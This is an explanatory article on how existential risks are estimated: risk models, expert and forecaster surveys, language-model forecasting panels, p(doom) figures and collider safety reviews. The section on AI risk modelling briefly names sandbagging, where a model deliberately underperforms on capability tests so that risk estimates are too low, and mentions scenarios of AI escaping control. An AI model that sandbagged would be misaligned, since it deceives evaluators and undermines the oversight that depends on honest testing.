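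Uncertainty can even raise the average if the premises are connected. Suppose the two premises are either both 10 per cent likely or both 90 per cent likely. Then their product is either 1 or 81 per cent, and the average is 41. As in the laboratory example, a shared cause can connect premises in this way, and Carlsmith's premises probably have some shared causes. For instance, if it is very hard to tell whether an AI system has the right goals, developers are more likely to deploy a dangerous one and less likely to notice in time to stop it.

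### Quantitative AI risk modelling in 2025 and 2026

Newer work on AI looks more like reactor safety analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step method and tests it on cyberattacks.

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack method produced 560 possibilities, so they kept a small set of plausible and representative ones. Next they split each scenario into four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They break the chance of success down further into a chain or small tree of steps. They then estimate every quantity for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.

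The next two steps bring in AI. The modellers choose measurable indicators, for now mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They then ask experts, for example, to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI model can do, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that model is to write the malware it needs. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test scores to probabilities. A single scenario may take the experts up to a month of part-time work. Finally, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

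Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack five times a year. An attack has three steps, with chances of 50, 20 and 10 per cent, and each success costs the victim $50 million. That makes 100 attempts a year, a 1 per cent chance of success and an expected loss of $50 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the middle step from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected loss becomes $200 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

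Easier attacks would probably also attract more criminals. If the number of groups also doubled, the loss would be $400 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They also set the probability of any route they haven't modelled to zero, and warn that their ranges are likely to understate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

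Researchers identify one shared cause of error that could outweigh everything else. Every estimate of AI's effect depends on tests of what AI models can do. If testers don't get the best out of a model, or if the model deliberately does badly (called sandbagging), all the estimates will be too low. Adding more scenarios would not correct that.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts, who found similar gaps across the field. Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Representing such links takes much more work as inputs are added, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. The models are also mostly static, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of the models'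 totals may in effect be lower bounds, because the models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but it can't show that the risk is low enough, because the true figure may be higher.

Validation is the hardest gap to close. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of the risk model instead. For example, uplift studies measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI model's help, and researchers could compare the results with what the experts predicted.

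None of this is yet an estimate of existential risk. Murray and colleagues measured cyber risk in dollars. They think their method would also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but they haven't tested it in depth on either, and a scenario in which AI escapes human control has no AI-free baseline to start from. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is.

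### Using a model without trusting its total

A model can help people find places to intervene even if they don't believe its final estimate. Hellman's example is Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000, when a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who knew this could have seen that the tyres were a problem without knowing the overall probability of a crash.

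Nuclear crises offer similar opportunities. At the height of the Cuban crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles because of orders already in force. A government could review such orders without knowing whether the annual risk of war is 0.02 per cent or 1 per cent. Hellman also suggests that analysts could concentrate on making major crises rarer. At least one such crisis has happened, so they would avoid the objection that they are putting numbers on something without precedent.

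The laboratory tree shows how a model can rank measures. When the tree includes symptomless infections, halving the number of needle accidents reduces the risk of an outbreak by about 16 per cent, while a test that finds half of the symptomless infections reduces it by about 50 per cent. Halving the health check's failures among workers with symptoms reduces it by less than 1 per cent. This order stays the same even if both accident rates are ten times as high as estimated, so the laboratory can choose the test without an accurate estimate of the total risk.

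The model's structure does need to be right. The original tree left out symptomless infections, so in that tree a health check that failed half as often would have halved the risk, and the laboratory would probably have spent its money on improving the check. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. It is encouraging if the models give different totals but the same measure works best in all of them. If the best measure also differs, the laboratory at least knows which assumption to investigate before it spends anything.

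## How reliable are the probabilities that experts and forecasters give?

Hellman had to guess how often a major crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and Carlsmith had to judge all six of his premises. Other assessors don't build a model and judge the whole risk directly. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45 per cent relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without pointing to a specific model, body of data or argument. These included every source that discussed artificial intelligence.

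Many sciences use expert opinion successfully where they lack measurements. But a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while someone who estimates a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century may never learn whether the estimate was good.

### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out. Utility is how far the results help people set priorities and explain them to others.

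| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
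| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Small groups have the most trouble finding the resources for the most rigorous methods. The ratings are also informal judgements, so a one-step difference between two methods means little.

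One person's opinion is weakest in how it handles uncertainty, because people are routinely overconfident, especially when their name is attached to a figure. A few hours of training with free tools can partly remedy this by teaching most people to be calibrated, which means that about 70 per cent of the things they call 70 per cent likely happen. Beard and colleagues found that few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had such training.

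### Ord's estimates

The best-known individual estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*, which Aird (2020) includes in a database of such estimates. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human causes, and 1 in 50 from other known human causes such as nanotechnology. He gives 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10,000 each for supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. These figures add up to nearly 19 per cent, or about 18 per cent if the risks are independent, while Ord's published total is 1 in 6, or 17 per cent.

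That small mismatch doesn't matter in a guide to orders of magnitude, where 1 in 10 covers anything from about 3 to 30 per cent. The claim that human-made risks far exceed natural ones holds despite this imprecision, since Ord estimates that they are about 900 times as large. Ord has since judged that the risk from climate change is lower than it looked, but even leaving it out would hardly change the total.

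Other people's figures differ by much more than a factor of ten. In Aird's database, James Fodor puts the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 per cent over a century, counting only one route to catastrophe, while Buck Shlegeris puts the risk from AI at 50 per cent. Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, but added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Aird also warns that many of these people had seen each other's estimates. Agreement among them may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judgements.

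### Structured ways of asking

Expert elicitation tries to improve experts' judgements by structuring how they give them. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator removes the names, circulates a summary and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds or disagree with somebody famous. Even so, some may shift towards the group just to avoid delaying it, so a newer procedure called IDEA drops the aim of consensus. Its participants discuss their differences openly, and then each submits a final estimate in private.

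The main drawback of consulting experts is the time and number of people it takes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that one American assessment of five nuclear power plants needed several hundred experts over several years.

Another approach is to give better judges more weight. Roger Cooke's method sets experts test questions whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out. Suppose two experts answer 20 questions, each time giving a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. If 18 of one expert's ranges contain the answer and nine of the other's do, the first expert gets more weight on the real question. Several studies have found that this weighting beats a simple average. Beard and colleagues doubt that it suits existential risk, because nobody knows whether skill on the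 test questions carries over to questions about extinction.

A good interviewer can also help. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and they tended to reject the idea outright. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can cause catastrophes, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and got them to describe what such a disease would have to be like. Most of them then gave usable answers that roughly agreed. One still thought it impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. An ordinary survey would have recorded a set of zeros. The specialists still refused to let Manheim quote them, because they thought even discussing such events could harm their reputations.

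### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to existential risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people whose forecasts on short-term questions had been unusually accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce figures that both groups could accept.

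The tournament had four stages. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, which debated the questions and wrote up the main arguments on each side. Prizes went to people who wrote good explanations. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly for this reason, and because short-term events that stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

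For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. If everyone else is trying to find the truth, doing the same should be the best way to predict their answers. But the method could also reward people for knowing their colleagues' opinions.

A catastrophe, for the tournament, was an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in population to below 5,000. These are the superforecasters' median answers for 2100, beside Ord's figures for existential catastrophe by 2120, all in per cent:

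| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 4 | 0.074 | 0.1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar causes | 0.05 | 0.0043 | 0.01 |
| All causes | 9.05 | 1 | 16.7 |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median probabilities, for all causes, as 20 per cent for catastrophe and 6 per cent for extinction. AI specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent and of extinction by AI at 3 per cent. Their extinction estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'.

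The two groups disagreed less about how likely an AI catastrophe, if one happens, is to kill everybody. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of this: 18 per cent for the superforecasters and 25 per cent for the AI specialists. Most of their disagreement was about whether such a catastrophe would happen. The superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe more likely than AI catastrophe, but extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. These forecasts are consistent because they imply that a nuclear catastrophe would have only about a 2 per cent chance of killing everybody.

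Adding or multiplying medians like these can mislead. The superforecasters' separate figures for extinction add up to about 0.47 per cent, less than half their total of 1 per cent. Some of the gap may represent causes that the questions didn't name, but the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three experts judge how likely superintelligence is, and how likely it would then be to kill everyone. They answer 10 and 90 per cent, 90 and 10 per cent, and 50 and 50 per cent. The median answers are 50 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 25 per cent, but the first two experts put the overall risk at 9 per cent, so the median overall risk is 9 per cent. Multiplying survey medians in a chain like Carlsmith's can therefore give a total that most of the experts would reject.

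### Why debate changed so few minds

Four months of debate and the chance to win money barely changed either group's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were seeking support for what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

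The format can't have helped, since participants commenting on the institute's announcement recall that teams communicated in writing and could wait more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. Forty-two per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. The experts' medians may therefore be a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

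People who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing a lot about machine learning is no reason to think nuclear war more likely, so their estimates probably depend partly on a general view of how fragile the world is.

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, to find the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for near-term events that would narrow this gap, but the most useful one they found would close it by only about 1 percentage point out of 20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration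 on AI Risk*. Much of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will arrive, because the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period, compared with 40 per cent for the worried group.

### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of people. The institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey it gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The blogger titotal quotes the result in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which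 is 750,000 times lower, and the median for extinction by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Either could have led people to give a particular kind of number. In everyday life, people usually see percentages between about 1 and 99, and they see long odds mostly in lotteries. The scientific estimate of the chance of an eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years is about 1 in 14,000, but titotal also describes somebody who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and guesses 5 per cent, because anything lower would sound overconfident.

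Professional forecasters are used to probabilities, and many of the experts already had settled views, so the question's format probably has a smaller effect on them. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate 750-fold. Until somebody repeats the experiment with experts, asking in both formats is an easy precaution.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that would have answers within a few years. The institute has now checked 38 of the 172, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

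Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

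Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, but the median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate. Participants' short-term accuracy was not detectably related to how likely they thought extinction was, so the results don't show which group to believe about 2100.

People who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI specialists in the top fifth had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by AI, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI specialists. But these scores do not settle how reliable the probabilities are either, because the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who had often discussed forecasts together.

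It would still be reasonable for the superforecasters to revise their figures for AI, because its progress surprised them so much. In a survey after the tournament, those who answered raised their probability of extinction by AI from 0.225 to 1 per cent on the assumption that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The AI specialists' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent on the same assumption. This suggests that faster progress would raise both groups' estimates but leave the specialists' six times as high.

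### How the figures have moved since 2022

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts from industry, universities and policy, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced with 339 members. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity. The conditional answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The unconditional ones appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also announced a panel made up entirely of language models. These are the medians for an AI-caused catastrophe, in per cent:

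| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Four language models, September 2026 | 0.47 | 6 | 12.3 |

The 2026 panel gave a lower figure for 2100, even when told to assume rapid progress, than the 2022 experts gave without that assumption. Slower progress can't explain the difference, because AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The likelier explanation is that the institute chose the two panels differently, in which case the figures don't show that experts have become less worried. The comparison within the 2026 panel is more informative, because the same people gave figures for both rapid and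 slow progress. They thought a catastrophe this century would be about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

Estimates also depend on how severe the event is. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 per cent, and the experts 62 per cent, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, so the superforecasters are not simply complacent about AI. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, charts a survey in which 272 experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent. That is about 70 times the expert panel's 0.3 per cent, but these experts are unlikely to have had the deaths of 800 million people in mind.

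### Language models as forecasters and panellists

The four models in the institute's automated panel were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. They can answer hundreds of questions and update their forecasts whenever the news changes. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. That test uses ordinary questions, though, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers don't yet know how much the models' success declines on less traditional ones. The four models' probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Their median probabilities for a catastrophe by 2100 were 12.3 per cent from AI and 19 per cent from all causes, close to the experts' 12 and 20 per cent in 2022. The models may well have learned those published figures in training, so the agreement is weak evidence that either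 set of figures is right.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether models could replace the experts in a Delphi study. They gave a model five expert personas, had each produce an estimate with reasons, and used another instance of the model as the facilitator. In one test, the panel had to predict how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of hacking tasks, given other agents' scores. The two leading models tested were off by about 5 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the predictions became little better than noise. The models had therefore been using what they knew about those agents and tasks, as a human expert would.

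The researchers also used models to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. The models' estimates agreed with the humans' on most quantities. They differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. A figure for extinction by 2100 would have the same weakness. The models were also overconfident. In the hacking tests, their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the test.

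Automation makes it easier to find out why a panel produced a particular estimate. In one of the cyberattack studies, the researchers learned from the models' written reasons that part of the disagreement came from an ambiguous question. They reworded it and ran the panel again, which would have taken months with human experts.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote a post that gave odds of more than one in ten that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. The post drew wide attention to "p(doom)", shorthand for someone's probability that AI causes such a disaster. Scribner collected other figures, including 99.99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10 to 20 per cent but said that giving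 any such figure was "just making a wild guess".

The figures don't all measure the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Scribner reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, introducing its automated panel, describes Amodei's 25 per cent as the chance of human extinction.

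Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not use such numbers. Their concern is legitimacy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and it can't explain a restriction by citing a probability that nobody can justify. They don't object to research on forecasting, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

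Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which has to rest on the forecaster's record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be good enough.

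The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, barely penalises forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. It is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. Someone who gives 1 per cent to a one-in-a-million event will almost always score 0.0001 instead of nearly zero. Giving 69 per cent instead of 70 to an ordinary event that then happens adds 0.0061 to the score, 61 times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers 10,000-fold and still score better overall than someone who judges them correctly but is slightly less accurate about ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never going below 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster.

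That number depends on which questions are asked. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1 per cent. A tournament could instead ask about 1,000 unrelated events that the forecaster rates at 1 per cent each. If the forecaster is right, about ten will happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or 1 in 23,000. The test would therefore soon reveal systematic exaggeration. It wouldn't prove that anyone could judge the risk of extinction by AI, but it could identify people whose estimates of 1 per cent are unreliable.

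Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. That seems plausible for the experts in the tournament. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and that is the only error about AI that anyone has been able to check.

A common defence is that a rough number is better than none. titotal illustrates it with the population of Tanzania. People who have never looked it up still know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. But common sense puts much narrower limits on a country's population than on the chance of extinction, where a guess can be wrong by a factor of a million without looking absurd. The defence is stronger when a decision can't wait. A government that lets companies release powerful models is in effect treating the risk as acceptable, whether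 or not it writes down a number, and writing one down at least lets critics challenge it.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) takes the risk seriously without settling on a probability. He describes agreeing to advise a new institute for AI safety despite not knowing how worried to be. If mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, but the tenth of a point is also a guess, and a choice between two safety projects would depend on estimates of how much each reduces the risk.

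In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want mainframes or laptops, so even a perfect forecast would not have saved it. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 3 per cent still wouldn't know whether to test models or restrict their release.

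Some decisions don't require agreement on the probability of a risk. Hadshar reports that the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction by AI differed eightfold. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share in their final answers. Agreement matters more for Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, a restriction on publishing AI models for anyone to use. The restriction would harm people who benefit from open models, and whether that harm is justified could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent.

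## What if the assessment itself is mistaken?

Scientific calculations of risk can be wrong, as forecasters' judgements can. Physicists had much better science to work with than anyone has for the risk from AI when they calculated that particle colliders are extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth, but critics still found gaps in several of their arguments. Colliders have caused no disaster, but the history of their safety reviews is a good guide to how far to trust a very small estimated probability.

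### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law article critical of the physicists, recounts how a reader's letter to *Scientific American* raised the fear of black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that fear in a published reply but mentioned another possible product, strangelets. The laboratory's director soon asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review three dangers:

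- A black hole might swallow the Earth.
- A collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in "strange" quarks, might absorb one nucleus after another until the whole Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across.

To be dangerous, a strangelet (a hypothetical lump of quark matter) would have to form in a collision violent enough to break most such lumps apart, last long enough to do harm, and carry a negative charge so that it attracted nuclei. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues thought theory alone ruled out such a strangelet. They also noted that the Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

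*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) addresses a gap in the Moon argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it makes keeps moving and probably breaks up, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The paper therefore considers cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about 1 in 10^19 per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC would be below 2 in a billion a year.

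This argument had gaps too. Kent (2000) played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, almost all of those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC would have time to start absorbing the matter around it. Kent also pointed out that the Moon argument relies on iron being a good stand-in for gold. If only collisions between gold-like nuclei count, the Moon's survival sets no limit on the risk. In a revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that unlucky assumptions could defeat both arguments, but they still considered the theory sufficient.

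### How small is small enough?

Jaffe and colleagues originally wrote that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, and Jaffe's group withdrew the phrase.

Kent later guessed how the mistake arose. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been exp(−10,000), which is practically zero. If the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be exp(−1), or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but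 very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in a billion a year, the chance of disaster over that period is 63 per cent.

The risk limit calculated for RHIC comes to 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years. Kent multiplied this by the world's 6 billion people to get 120 expected deaths, and argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. British rules for radioactive waste treat a risk above 1 in a million a year as unacceptable even when only about five people would die. Applied to everyone on Earth, the same standard would require a risk below about 1 in 10^15 a year, two million times lower than the annual limit for RHIC.

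Álvaro de Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others compared the limit with the natural risk from asteroids, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that many more die of natural causes. Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. The criticism was that the physicists had called the limits reassuring without asking how much risk the public would accept.

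### Black holes and extra dimensions

In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers concluded that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. They assumed that space has only three dimensions. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the basis for that conclusion. In 2001 physicists suggested that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, might make a black hole every second if space has extra dimensions.

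A CERN panel answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had observed this radiation. A year later William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, co-wrote a paper that called the radiation's existence an open question, though Unruh thought physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

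Comparisons with cosmic rays couldn't show that black holes from the LHC would be safe, because a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth while a slow one from the LHC might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for denser targets and found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of old stars. These would have trapped even fast black holes, and should have disappeared long ago if such black holes were dangerous. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official assessment, combined this argument with Hawking's.

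Johnson objects that Ellis and colleagues also cited the Earth's own survival, although Giddings and Mangano could not guarantee that the Earth would trap a black hole. The objection is only partly fair, since the assessment discusses the difference in speed. The Earth's survival since the LHC began colliding protons in 2009 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the worst case Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the planet.

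A correction to a risk assessment can itself be mistaken. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare, because nobody could observe a destroyed Earth. They relied instead on the Earth's formation 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, reasoning that most civilisations would have arisen earlier if catastrophes were frequent. They put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year. Thomas disputes the kind of selection effect they were correcting for.

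Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, showed that the Earth's late formation doesn't imply that planetary catastrophes are rare. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to last until observers evolve as one that forms early. Tegmark and Bostrom's revised argument uses the formation date only to estimate the risk of empty space collapsing, which could also destroy a region before any planets formed there.

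### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson from these reviews. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

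Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The physicists could cut the total by almost half by halving the chance of a flaw, but refining their calculation until the first term was zero would hardly change it.

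Correcting for model error, the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong, matters only for very small probabilities. If the calculated risk is 10 per cent, as in Ord's estimate for AI, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw can raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though that estimate has other problems. But the same chance of a flaw could dominate a figure like Ord's 1 in a million for asteroids and comets.

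### How often do scientific arguments fail?

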